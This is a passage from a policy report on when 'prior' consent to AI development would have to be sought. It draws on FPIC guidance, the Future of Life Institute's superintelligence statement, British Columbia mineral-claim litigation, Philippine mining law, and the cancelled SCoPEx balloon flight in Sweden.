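# When "prior" consent to AI development would have to be obtained

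## What "prior" consent requires, and the stages of AI development

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the international human rights standard under which Indigenous peoples may accept or refuse projects that affect them or their territories, usually mines, dams, plantations or forestry schemes. Consent counts only if they give it voluntarily (free), before the project goes ahead (prior) and with a proper understanding of what it involves (informed).

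Some people who want to stop or slow the most advanced AI now argue that it should not be developed without the public's agreement. Any such demand raises the question of when a developer would have to ask, which is separate from whose agreement would count. Practitioners of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) have worked on this question of timing for years. A mine begins when a company stakes a claim or breaks ground, but an AI model comes out of years of research, construction, training and testing, with no obvious starting point.

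### The right and its limits

The United Nations (2007) set out FPIC in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP). Articles 19 and 32(2) matter most for timing. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own representative institutions, to obtain their consent before "adopting and implementing legislative or administrative measures" that may affect them. Under Article 32(2), Indigenous peoples' consent must come before the state approves "any project affecting their lands or territories", particularly mining and water projects. Both articles tie consent to an official act, so they presuppose a government that is about to make a decision.

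The right to consent belongs to a people as a whole, and individual members cannot hold or exercise it, according to *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the UN Human Rights Council. The Expert Mechanism grounded the right in self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight a refusal carries. Barelli (2015), in *Development projects and indigenous peoples' land*, traced article 32(2) of UNDRIP to a 1993 draft, essentially the work of independent experts and Indigenous representatives, under which Indigenous peoples could require states to obtain their consent before approving a project. Several governments objected to what they saw as a veto over national development. The final text is weaker, requiring states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, but the governments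 failed to get even weaker wording, such as a duty to use their best efforts. Barelli concludes that the article gives Indigenous peoples more than a right to be consulted but less than a general veto. The Expert Mechanism takes a firmer position on projects likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or land. It says the state needs the people's consent for these projects, and that a state that proceeds after a refusal enters "a legal grey area". UNDRIP is a declaration, so it does not bind states in the way a treaty does, though they can write it into national law.

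This dispute affects timing. A government can hold a consultation rather late and still adjust a plan, but a refusal can only have an effect while the project can still be stopped. A real right to say no therefore favors asking early.

### What "prior" means in practice

The most practical guidance is in *Free Prior and Informed Consent*, a 2016 manual that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wrote with six aid organisations for people who run development projects. Under its definition, project staff must seek consent "sufficiently in advance of any authorization or commencement of activities". They should ask while the plan is still taking shape, rather than wait until they need the community's approval.

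Authorisation and commencement are separate events, and on a plain reading consent is due before whichever comes first. A ministry may grant a permit years before anyone digs, or a company may clear ground before it has a permit. In either case, the community should already have had the chance to give or refuse consent.

FAO doesn't say how many days count as "sufficiently" in advance, because the time needed depends on how the community makes decisions. Project staff should tell people that they may answer "we don't know" and take as long as they need. A deadline imposed from outside would also breach the "free" part of the standard, which excludes external timelines, bribery and intimidation.

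The Expert Mechanism is stricter about how early consent must be sought. It says the consent process should come before "any other decisions allowing a proposal to proceed", and it places consultation in the conceptualisation and design phases, before anyone has settled the crucial details. It cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which used the terms "early stage" and "early notice" in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), a case about logging and mining concessions. If "any other decisions" includes private ones, a company's choice to fund a project or pick a site could count, and the deadline would fall well before the first permit application. That reading goes somewhat beyond the cases the study discusses, but it matters for AI because companies make most of the decisions.

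A case from India shows how much time a proper process can take. In 2013 India's Supreme Court affirmed that village councils had the final say on whether a company, Vedanta/Sterlite, could mine bauxite in the Niyamgiri hills in Odisha, the homeland of the Dongria and Kutia Kondh peoples. According to FAO, the charity ActionAid handed out leaflets and posters in the local language well before the meetings. Twelve councils then met over more than a month, in heavy rain and during a busy cultivation season, while the court kept the company's people away. The councils unanimously refused. The case illustrates adequate time better than early consultation, because the villages voted only after the dispute had reached the Supreme Court.

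Asking for consent early makes it harder to inform people properly. FAO wants the community to know the project's nature, size, pace, duration, reversibility and scope, and to have a preliminary assessment of its economic, social, cultural and environmental effects. At the conceptualisation phase, the developer may not yet have much of this information, so people asked to consent then would be deciding with only a rough idea of the project.

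FAO addresses this problem by letting the community revisit its first decision. Under FAO's manual, staff should provide information before each phase, from conceptualisation, design and proposal through execution to the period after evaluation. The community gives or withholds consent separately for distinct phases. It can also reconsider after a material change, meaning a change in the activity, or new information about it, large enough to reopen consent. FAO sets no minimum size for such a change, but it advises the parties to agree beforehand on the conditions that would restart the consent process.

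A community may also withdraw its consent at any stage, and FAO recommends that the agreement include terms for withdrawal and an exit strategy. The parties should settle which situations would halt the work, whether it would stop gradually or abruptly, how to verify that it had stopped, and how it could restart. These terms are more concrete than most public discussion of pausing AI.

### A starting rule and a renewal rule

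FPIC guidance combines two requirements, which this report separates into a starting rule and a renewal rule. Under the starting rule, nobody may authorise or begin the project until the people affected have had the chance to refuse it, early enough for a refusal to change the plan. Under the renewal rule, the developer must ask again at each new phase and after any material change, and the people affected may withdraw consent between those points.

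Both rules appear in the other main guidance, though the emphasis differs. The UN-REDD Programme, the UN's scheme for reducing emissions from deforestation, issued FPIC guidelines in 2013, and FAO based its own definitions partly on them. UN-REDD counts the time between the request for consent and the community's answer as part of "prior", so work waits while the community deliberates. The Expert Mechanism says a general statement of consent is inadequate if it does not acknowledge the different phases of development, or the project's entire scope or impact. It also says that consent must be "ongoing" and that the parties should decide when to review it.

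A 2020 briefing from Columbia University ties the renewal of consent to permits, so the developer needs consent before each stage of authorisation. For a mine, this will often give the same result as FAO's phases, because exploration, construction and extraction tend to need separate permits. The results differ where one licence covers several phases, or where no licence exists. Developers can train most AI models without anyone's permission, so a renewal rule based on permits would apply at few points in AI development, compared with many for a rule based on phases of work.

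Neither rule can replace the other. Without a renewal rule, a community that consents to exploration may find that it has, in effect, consented to the mine. If a developer seeks consent only at later phases, the community has already lost the chance to shape the project. When a developer has gone ahead without consent, FAO provides for remedies that include restitution and compensation, and the work either stops permanently or continues only under a new agreement that meets all FPIC requirements.

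### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies build these models in different ways, but the work usually passes through the following stages.

Development starts with a research agenda. Managers decide what kind of system to aim for, and researchers test new designs, data and training methods on small models. They can train a series of increasingly large models and plot how performance improves to estimate what a much larger one would achieve before paying for it. Much of this work looks like ordinary computer science, and some of it appears in published papers.

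The company also needs chips and data centres. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, connected to work as one machine, and a great deal of electricity. Because buildings and power connections take a long time to arrange, companies commit to data centres before they know which models will run there. They can later use the same data centre to train several models and to serve customers.

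Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The computer gives the model a stretch of text with the next token (roughly a word or part of one) hidden. The model assigns a probability to each possible token, and the computer slightly adjusts every parameter to make the correct one more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next token.

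Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators can use this figure because it can be estimated before a run begins, and some rules attach duties to runs above a compute threshold. It is less useful for predicting what the finished model will be able to do. A run can last for months, and engineers save copies of the model along the way, so they can pause the run, test a copy and resume.

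A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a usable product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and developers adjust it to make successful approaches more likely. Post-training can add substantial abilities, and a company can repeat it many times on the same pretrained model.

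In testing, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the results are poor, the developer may do more post-training. Testing often starts before training has finished and may continue after release.

Internal use means that the developer uses the model in its own business, for example to write code or run experiments for the next model. This can begin before the public knows the model exists.

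The company can release the model in two main ways. It can offer the model as an online service, which it can change or switch off, or it can publish the parameters for anyone to download. It cannot recall downloaded copies.

Developers normally start work on a successor before they release the current model. They may reuse the data centres, the data and even the pretrained model, and they may train the successor on text that the earlier model produced.

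FAO divides a project into identification, formulation, implementation and closure, and consent is due before implementation. The table matches the stages of AI development to that cycle. This matching is an inference, because FAO did not write its manual with AI in mind and no published guidance seems to apply the FPIC timing rule to AI stage by stage.

| Stage of AI development | Nearest FAO phase (inferred) | What a refusal could still prevent |
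|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Identification | The whole line of work, though there is little yet to describe |
| Chips and data centres | Formulation of the model; implementation of the building | The capacity for larger runs |
| Pretraining | Implementation | The existence of the model |
| Post-training | Implementation, new phase | Added abilities, but not the pretrained model |
| Testing | Implementation, with evaluation | Internal use and release, if testing comes first |
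| Internal use | Implementation, new phase | The model's use in the company's own work, including research |
| Release | Implementation, new phase | Public access |
| Successor | Identification of a new project | The next model, but not what the last one contributed to it |

Pretraining is the most natural candidate for "commencement", because that is when a particular model starts to exist. But as the row above it shows, the company has already bought the chips by then and has strong financial reasons to use them, and the Expert Mechanism would probably regard a first request at that point as late. Seeking consent at the research agenda stage would avoid this problem, but people would then have to judge a system whose abilities even its designers can only estimate.

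The closure phase has no real counterpart in AI development. When a development project ends, FAO's staff write up what they learned. AI developers go from one model to the next with overlapping teams and equipment, so people would constantly dispute whether something is a new phase or a new project. Nobody can now satisfy the starting rule for AI as a whole, because the work began decades ago. The rule could still apply to a particular model, a particular data centre or a defined goal that no one has yet reached.

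### "Strong public buy-in"

Superintelligence is a goal of that last kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched the statement in October 2025 with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in".

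In FPIC terms, this rule covers only the start of development, which must wait until the public supports it. Once the prohibition was lifted, nothing in the text would require anyone to ask the public again, even if the technology turned out differently from what people had been told. "Buy-in" is also a looser term than consent. It could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a favourable opinion poll, and the signatories did not specify which.

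At the same time, the institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the 64% consisted of 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Nearly half of that majority therefore rejected development outright rather than waiting for better evidence.

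The organiser of a campaign commissioned this poll, which covers one country and did not put the statement itself to respondents. The 64% figure concerns safety, the statement's other condition, and does not show what people think about requiring public buy-in. Superintelligence is also defined loosely. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that a developer would reach sooner than "essentially all".

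In the same release, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable, and added, "We did." The poll deserves attention as evidence of public opinion, but as a request for consent it falls well short of the FPIC standard, under which a community deliberates together, at its own pace, on information about a specific proposal, and its answer has consequences. Respondents may not have expected their answers to have consequences, since a majority believed that superhuman AI would be developed anyway, according to the institute's fuller analysis, Future of Life Institute (2025).

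The word "development" poses the harder problem for timing, because the institute did not say which act it covers. The institute had been more specific in its open letter of March 2023, when it called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Supporters of the 2025 statement seem to have had different acts in mind. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official whom Hardin quotes, said that such technology "must not be unleashed" until developers know it cannot escape human control, which sounds like a rule about release. Others spoke of a race to build it.

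The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, proposed a narrow reading of it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. On his reading, nobody should take an action that has a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. This would leave most research and nearly all current products unrestricted. Of the stages above, it would probably cover a late training run but not the data centre, although the decisive run would be hard to identify if capability grows gradually.

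Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, raised an objection that applies to broader readings. Mowshowitz quotes him as troubled by a ban until safety is proven, because he could not see how existing research would proceed in practice. The worry has some merit. If scientists need to study near-superintelligent systems to reach a consensus on safety, and "development" includes building those systems, the prohibition would block the evidence needed to lift it. Others in the exchange replied that developers can make a safety case before they build, as developers of other dangerous technologies do. That seems right for evidence such as proofs about a design, but less so for behaviour that appears only in a trained model.

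Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that campaigners against child labour had rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's point is a good defence of issuing the statement without defining its terms, but a consent rule would need definitions, because a developer has to know which act to postpone while it waits for an answer.

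### The missing territory

The main difference between AI and the projects for which the UN developed FPIC is land. The Expert Mechanism says consent is particularly relevant to lands and resources because control over them is an important part of self-determination. Article 26 of the UN declaration recognises a right to own, use, develop and control traditional territories. A people's authority to refuse a mine follows fairly directly, because the land is theirs and they have their own institutions for deciding what happens on it.

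The timing rule is also easier to apply to a territory, because a company that brings a drill across the boundary has clearly begun its project. AI development has no such boundary. A data centre's neighbours may have a claim about water, noise or power, but people on other continents will use the model trained there, or lose work because of it. Outsiders also cannot see when training begins.

FPIC extends beyond territory to some extent. The Expert Mechanism accepts that states may need consent for extractive activities outside Indigenous lands, depending on the likely effects, and article 19 applies to laws whether or not they concern land. FPIC can also apply to measures that affect the whole of society, when they affect Indigenous peoples in ways they do not affect others. FAO and its partners go further and hold that all people affected by a project have a right to take part in decisions,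 in ways consistent with FPIC's principles. Even so, these extensions start from identifiable communities and a describable project. A demand that the general public consent to superintelligence relies on the same principle but lacks the territorial right that gives it legal force.

FPIC applies directly to some parts of AI development. A data centre on Indigenous land is a project under article 32(2) of the United Nations declaration. FPIC may also apply to training data. Articles 11 and 31 cover cultural and intellectual property and traditional knowledge, so on a reasonable reading, a developer would need consent before collecting recordings or texts of that kind for pretraining, months or years before the training run.

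## Mining in British Columbia and the Philippines: consent at the first claim and at each later phase

Mines begin gradually too. A prospector acquires rights to a piece of ground, looks for minerals, drills, raises money and applies for permits, but rarely opens a mine. A government that has to consult Indigenous peoples before mining begins must decide which of these steps counts as the beginning. British Columbia chose a fairly late step, and two First Nations (the usual name for most of Canada's Indigenous peoples) challenged that choice in court. The Philippines chose an earlier step and requires consent, while British Columbia requires only consultation.

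### A claim for $35

The British Columbia dispute concerns the first formal step, the mineral claim. Under a mining law with origins in 1859, "free miners" can acquire rights to minerals on public land. Justice Ross of the Supreme Court of British Columbia described the system in the trial judgment, *Gitxaala v. British Columbia (Chief Gold Commissioner)* (2023). Any adult living in Canada could buy a free miner certificate for $25, and a company could buy one for $500. Until 2004, miners had to visit a site to stake a claim. The province then moved the system online and divided its map into cells of about 20 hectares. A miner selected any available cells and paid $1.75 a hectare, or about $35 a cell, and the claim took effect on payment. One claim could cover up to 100 cells, or roughly 2,000 hectares, for about $3,500.

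The registry sent the miner a notice naming any First Nation that claimed the same land, but sent no notice to the First Nation. Officials began to arrange notices to First Nations in about 2021, but the judge had no evidence that these were being sent when he heard the case.

Buying a claim gave the holder the exclusive right to explore that ground. The holder could camp there, take samples and dig with hand tools, but could have no more than five unfilled pits at a time, each at most 1.2 metres deep. The regulations capped production at 1,000 tonnes of ore per cell per year. The holder also gained a form of property in the minerals, which could attract investors, and could later convert the claim into a mining lease. To keep a claim in force, the holder had to do some work each year or pay a fee instead, and the oldest claim still in force was 130 years old.

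Officials consulted First Nations only when a miner wanted to go further.

| Step | What it allowed | Consultation under the system Ross reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral claim | Exploring and sampling with hand tools | None |
| Exploration permit | Exploring with machinery or explosives | Before the permit |
| Mining lease | Holding the minerals for up to 30 years | Before the lease, although the law obliged officials to grant it |
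| Mine permit | Commercial production | Before the permit |

Very few claims become mines. In February 2022, the province had 32,541 mineral claims, 449 mineral leases and 16 major mines, according to its evidence to the Supreme Court of British Columbia. It usually registered 5,000 to 6,000 new claims a year and granted two to four leases. One lease can absorb many claims, so these figures understate the chance that a claim will lead somewhere. Even so, a duty to consult at the claim stage would require many consultations about land that will never be mined.

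### The case for consulting later

Canadian governments can owe a duty to consult before a First Nation has proved its rights in court or settled them by treaty. Under *Haida Nation*, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision, the duty arises when the government knows that a First Nation claims a right or territory, the government is considering some action, and that action might harm what the First Nation claims. The two petitioners in the mineral claims case, Gitxaała Nation on the north coast and Ehattesaht First Nation on Vancouver Island, had no treaties and had not yet established title to the land at issue. British Columbia accepted that the first two parts of the test were met, so the dispute was about whether registering a mineral claim could harm the rights or territory they claimed.

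The province told the Supreme Court of British Columbia that any harm was too slight to count. It argued that its guidance to miners allowed only "nil or negligible" disturbance, and that nobody could dig close to 1,000 tonnes with hand tools. Claims were also temporary, it said, and about a quarter of them lapsed each year, returning control of the land and minerals to the government. A claim was personal property, comparable to a commercial fishing licence, rather than an interest in land. If a First Nation later won title, the miner would need its consent to continue, or the government would have to justify overriding it, which the province thought it could hardly ever do. The province therefore expected holders to abandon their claims.

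British Columbia's best precedent came from Saskatchewan. In *Buffalo River Dene Nation* (2015), Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal held that the government could auction permits to explore for oil sands without first consulting the First Nation. The permits gave companies no right to enter the land. Companies needed a second approval for that, and they didn't have to submit a plan until that stage. The judges reasoned that the government and the First Nation had nothing meaningful to consult about before then, which is a serious objection to seeking consent early.

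### Why the duty began at the claim

Justice Ross rejected nearly all of the province's case on physical harm. He wrote that the removal of minerals is permanent even if the claim is temporary. Registration also transferred part of the ownership of minerals that the First Nations said were theirs, along with the chance to raise money on them. He held that the government could not decide alone that the digging was negligible, because the effect must be judged from the First Nation's perspective. He distinguished the Saskatchewan case because the Buffalo River Dene had claimed only rights to hunt, trap and fish on the surface, while Gitxaała and Ehattesaht claimed the minerals too. He preferred a 2012 decision by the Yukon Court of Appeal, which had found a duty to consult over mineral claims in that territory.

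Ross found that the loss of particular places was a second kind of harm. Gitxaała people have collected ochre for paint at a site called Ksgaxlam for centuries. They also believe that supernatural beings have dens elsewhere in the territory, and they keep the locations secret. Even light digging could permanently ruin such a place. To help outsiders understand, Ross asked how Catholics would react to a mineral claim at Lourdes, or Jews to one at the Western Wall.

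The Supreme Court of British Columbia also treated consultation at later steps as irrelevant to whether the province owed it at the claim stage, so a promise to consult before the mine permit does not excuse a failure to consult on the claim. Under the *Haida* test, a court looks at the circumstances at each stage of the process. Canadian law therefore contains something close to a renewal rule, since each new government decision can trigger its own duty to consult.

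Two of the First Nations' arguments failed. The first was that the claims system overrode their own laws, which in Gitxaała's case let hereditary chiefs control who may enter the land. Ross answered that the province has to administer land while title is unsettled, and that this argument would require it to consult on practically everything it did there. The second, made by Gitxaała, was that a mining project gathers momentum, so consultation at the permit stage cannot stop a "runaway train". The province pointed to several advanced mine proposals that had not gone ahead because First Nations raised environmental concerns, and Ross accepted that no such momentum existed.

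Because Ross rejected the momentum argument, the ruling is narrower than it may look. Gitxaała and Ehattesaht won because registering a claim immediately took something from them. Ross did not hold that a harmless first step requires consultation because of what might follow it. Anyone using the case to support early consent for another technology would need to show that the early step itself causes a loss, or make a better argument about momentum than the one he rejected.

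### A remedy that left existing claims in place

In September 2023 the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared that the province had breached its duty by setting up automatic registration with no system for consultation. The declaration covered the whole province, but Justice Ross suspended it for 18 months to give officials time to design a new process. He refused to halt new registrations. He also refused to cancel the claims the First Nations had singled out, because miners had relied in good faith on a system everyone presumed valid. One holder had told the court that losing five claims on Banks Island, in Gitxaała territory, would cost the owners at least $163,000.

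So miners kept the advantage they had gained without consultation, even after a ruling that the government should have consulted first. Courts have good reasons to protect people who followed the rules of the time. But when they do, a challenge brought after the first step can change the system for later applicants without reversing the original loss.

Eighteen months was also quick for mining reform. British Columbia had tried to rewrite its mining law between 2017 and 2019, but gave up when the industry thought the proposals went too far and First Nations thought they did not go far enough. Yukon was still working on its reforms more than a decade after its own court ruling. In March 2025, as the suspension ran out, British Columbia began consulting First Nations before registering new claims. Fasken's *UNDRIP in Action* (2025) noted that the province was still reforming the legislation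 when the appeal ruling came.

### The appeal

Section 3 of British Columbia's 2019 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA) requires the government to take "all measures necessary" to make provincial laws consistent with UNDRIP. Ross had decided that courts could not rule on whether a law was consistent, and the First Nations appealed that part of the decision. On 5 December 2025 the British Columbia Court of Appeal disagreed with Ross, by two judges to one, and declared the mineral claims regime inconsistent with article 32(2) of UNDRIP, the provision on consent to projects.

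Justice Dickson, writing for the majority, found the regime "manifestly inconsistent" with the article. The province had denied the inconsistency at trial but had conceded it by the time of this judgment. Dickson thought such denials were why courts had to be involved. If a government could deny that a law conflicted with UNDRIP, and no court could rule on the matter, First Nations would have a right under section 3 but no way to enforce it. Ng Ariss Fong's *UNDRIP* (2025), a commentary by the law firm that represented Gitxaała, quotes long passages of the judgment.

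Justice Riley agreed with the majority that the Act had brought UNDRIP into provincial law, but dissented over who should apply it. He read section 3 as directing the government to work towards consistency over an open-ended period, in cooperation with Indigenous peoples, so a court should not test a particular law against UNDRIP while that work is under way. He added that First Nations could litigate their rights through the existing system. His reading of section 3 is reasonable because the section is addressed to "the government", though it would leave First Nations with little recourse under the Act if the government stopped cooperating.

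Neither court gave the First Nations a veto. The judges enforced a duty to consult, even though the appeal concerned an article about consent. In *Gitxaala and the Conundrum of UNDRIP Implementing Legislation*, law professor Bankes (2025) explains that the province had not appealed the finding that it had failed to consult. Dickson therefore only had to hold that article 32(2) requires at least as much as the constitutional duty to consult, so a regime that breached the duty was also inconsistent with the article. She did not need to decide what more "consent" requires. Bankes also notes that Dickson declared the regime inconsistent with UNDRIP, which is weaker than declaring it invalid.

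Gitxaała's own lawyers at Ng Ariss Fong accept that the court did not require the government to obtain Indigenous consent, but some supporters have described the result more strongly. MiningWatch Canada's *Supreme Court of Canada Approves MiningWatch Intervention in Gitxaała Challenge* (2026) describes the appeal judges as ruling that the claims regime violated "the requirement for consent", which is more than they had to decide.

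### Appeal and repeal in 2026

The province appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which agreed to hear the case. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* (2026) says the appeal raises questions about whether the staking model is viable and how secure early mineral rights are. McCarthy Tétrault's *B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP* warned more broadly that opponents of resource projects might gain a new basis for challenging provincial approvals. By July, many mining executives were wondering when the legal position would become clear, according to Tomesco's *British Columbia mining hampered by DRIPA 'confusion'* (2026).

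British Columbia's new Conservative government plans to repeal DRIPA, which may settle part of the case before the court rules. In early December 2026, its attorney general, Caroline Elliott, said that repeal would make the issues in the appeal "moot" and that the province had asked the court to wait until after the first legislative session (Powless 2026, *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring session*).

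Repealing the statute on which the First Nations won their appeal would probably not remove the duty to consult before registering a claim, because Ross based that duty on section 35 of Canada's constitution, which a province cannot repeal. In British Columbia, the argument that the first formal step requires consultation therefore has much stronger legal support than any argument that it requires consent.

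### Consultation at later phases

The evidence on how well later consultation works is mixed, and both sides found support in the same incident. Ehattesaht people revere the quartz crystals in their territory. In 2018 Forest Crystals, a company with mineral claims there, dug for crystals by hand and exceeded the permitted limits. An inspector stopped the work. When the company applied for a permit to continue, the province refused because of the possible effects on Aboriginal interests.

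The province told the Supreme Court of British Columbia that the system had worked. Chief Simon John of Ehattesaht replied that the damage came before any application, when the company removed crystals under its claim. Justice Ross would not base a duty to consult on the chance that miners would break the rules, but he accepted that even authorised digging had disregarded Ehattesaht's rights. A refusal at the second step stopped the project, but only after the company had removed crystals.

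The Yellow Giant Mine on Banks Island went through consultation twice, once for its exploration permit and once for its mine permit. Gitxaała said that the process was hasty and that officials favoured the company. The mine closed, toxic spills occurred in 2015, and the site was still contaminated when Ng Ariss Fong wrote about it ten years later. The province blamed the operators for breaching their permits and prosecuted them. The operators may well have been to blame, but Gitxaała had no power to refuse either permit, even though it was consulted on both.

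Consultation over mining leases may have achieved even less. Once an applicant met formal conditions such as paying a fee and publishing a notice, the law required the Chief Gold Commissioner to issue the lease. Ross called the impact of consulting at that stage questionable, though he did not have to decide the point. A phase is a useful point for seeking consent only if the official in charge can still refuse permission.

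British Columbia issued an environmental assessment certificate in 2014 for KSM, a large undeveloped gold mine owned by Seabridge Gold. It later declared the project "substantially started", so the company did not need a new assessment. In June 2026 another judge, Justice Emily Burke, ruled that the province had not properly consulted the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation before making this declaration, according to *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation on northwest gold mine* (Chiang, 2026). The nation said the declaration had "effectively greenlit" the mine. Burke sent the decision back to the environment ministry and gave the nation 90 days to make its case.

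Developers benefit from different definitions of "started" at different stages of a project. A company that must obtain consent before it starts will want the start to mean something late, such as digging the pit, but once it has an approval that it could lose through delay, it will want its early works to count. A timing rule needs the same definition in both situations. Failing that, the people affected should have a say in whether the project has started, which is roughly what Burke required.

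### The Philippine rule

In the Philippines, the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 bars government agencies from issuing or renewing a concession, licence or lease in an ancestral domain until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples certifies that the community has given its free, prior, informed and written consent. Communities may also stop or suspend a project that has not gone through this process. A refusal should therefore block the permit, which is more than either First Nation won in British Columbia.

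The commission's Administrative Order No. 3 of 2012 requires consent very early. It covers mineral exploration, development and exploitation, as well as feasibility studies. A feasibility study may transfer no minerals and hardly disturb the ground, so on Ross's reasoning it might not trigger any duty. The Philippine order applies to whole categories of activity, so the community does not have to prove that a particular step would harm it. This avoids most of the argument that took up 14 days of hearings in Vancouver. The disadvantage, as with any early request, is that nobody can yet describe the mine.

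Consent to exploration should not count as consent to extraction, because a community may accept a few drill holes and still refuse an open pit. The order covers both activities, but that alone does not show whether one agreement can authorise both. The answer depends partly on the type of permit. Under the Philippine Mining Act of 1995, a company can begin with an exploration permit. If it then shows that a mine would be feasible, it gains an exclusive right to a production agreement for that area. That agreement is a new grant from the government, so the company should need a new certificate of consent.

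A company can also sign a production-sharing agreement at the outset that covers everything from exploration to extraction. The wording of the two statutes might then require only one certificate, so any requirement to obtain consent again before extraction would have to come from the commission's rules or the community's own agreement with the company. A community is safest if it states in writing that its consent ends with exploration.

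Even a good rule does little for people whose land a company has already entered. The Philippine arm of TVI Pacific, a Canadian mining company, began operations at Mount Canatuan on Mindanao in 1994, three years before the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act. It later dug an open-pit gold mine on the mountain, which the Subanon people hold sacred. In 2011 the company admitted wrongdoing and took part in a cleansing ritual.

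The admission came 17 years after the company arrived. It may have mattered a great deal to the Subanon, and such an admission can support a claim for compensation, but by then they could no longer choose to leave the mountain as it was. The case also shows a weakness in tying consent to new permits. A company already at work when the law changes may not need another permit for years, so legislators would have to say whether the new rule applies to projects under way.

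### The comparison with AI

None of these judges or officials was considering AI, so the comparison is an inference. A mineral claim resembles an early, cheap step that gives a developer an advantage, and exploration resembles a small training run done to learn whether a large one will pay. A rule on the Philippine model would require consent for the small run, and perhaps for a study of whether to attempt the large one. Ross's reasoning is harder to apply to AI. A claim excludes everyone else from a piece of ground and gives the holder minerals that may belong to someone else, whereas a small training run leaves competitors free to do the same and usually takes nothing from an identifiable community, unless the training data came from one. The small run is closer to the Saskatchewan permits, which could not affect anyone's land until the company sought a second approval. But the Saskatchewan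 judges could wait because they knew a second approval was coming, while an AI company can usually go from the small run to the large one without applying to anyone.

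## SCoPEx: an objection raised at the research stage

In 2021 researchers from Harvard University planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden that would have released nothing into the air. The Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Sámi people in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, objected, largely because of what the research might lead to. Justice Ross later rejected a similar argument from Gitxaała about the momentum of mining projects. The flight never took place, and by 2024 the researchers had given up the whole experiment.

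### The flight near Kiruna

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a study of solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or balloons would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. According to *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock, the Harvard professors who started the project, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted to measure how such particles behave in a plume. The researchers planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, from a gondola under a balloon, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. They would then have compared the particles' spread with computer simulations.

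The flight planned for June 2021 was a step before that. The team wanted to check that it could steer the gondola with a winch and propellers, and that the power, navigation and communication systems worked. The balloon would have carried no particles and no equipment for releasing them, according to the *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement*. It would have taken off from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in Sápmi, the Sámi homeland. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation had already launched hundreds of balloons from Esrange, and said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight was "not an active geoengineering experiment".

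Before the flight could go ahead, an outside advisory committee that Harvard had set up in 2019 still had to recommend it. The Swedish Space Corporation would then decide whether the flight was lawful and ethically appropriate.

Åsa Larsson Blind, the Saami Council's vice-president, said the council knew nothing about SCoPEx until February 2021, when two groups that oppose geoengineering, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group, alerted it. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023), a study of the dispute, quotes her account. Tom Goldtooth, who runs the Indigenous Environmental Network, said Indigenous objections had ended an earlier plan to fly near Tucson, Arizona.

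On 24 February the council and three Swedish environmental groups sent the advisory committee an open letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), asking it to cancel the flight. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it would not go ahead with the flight. The committee had called for a postponement and recommended "societal engagement" in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, AFP reported in *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021).

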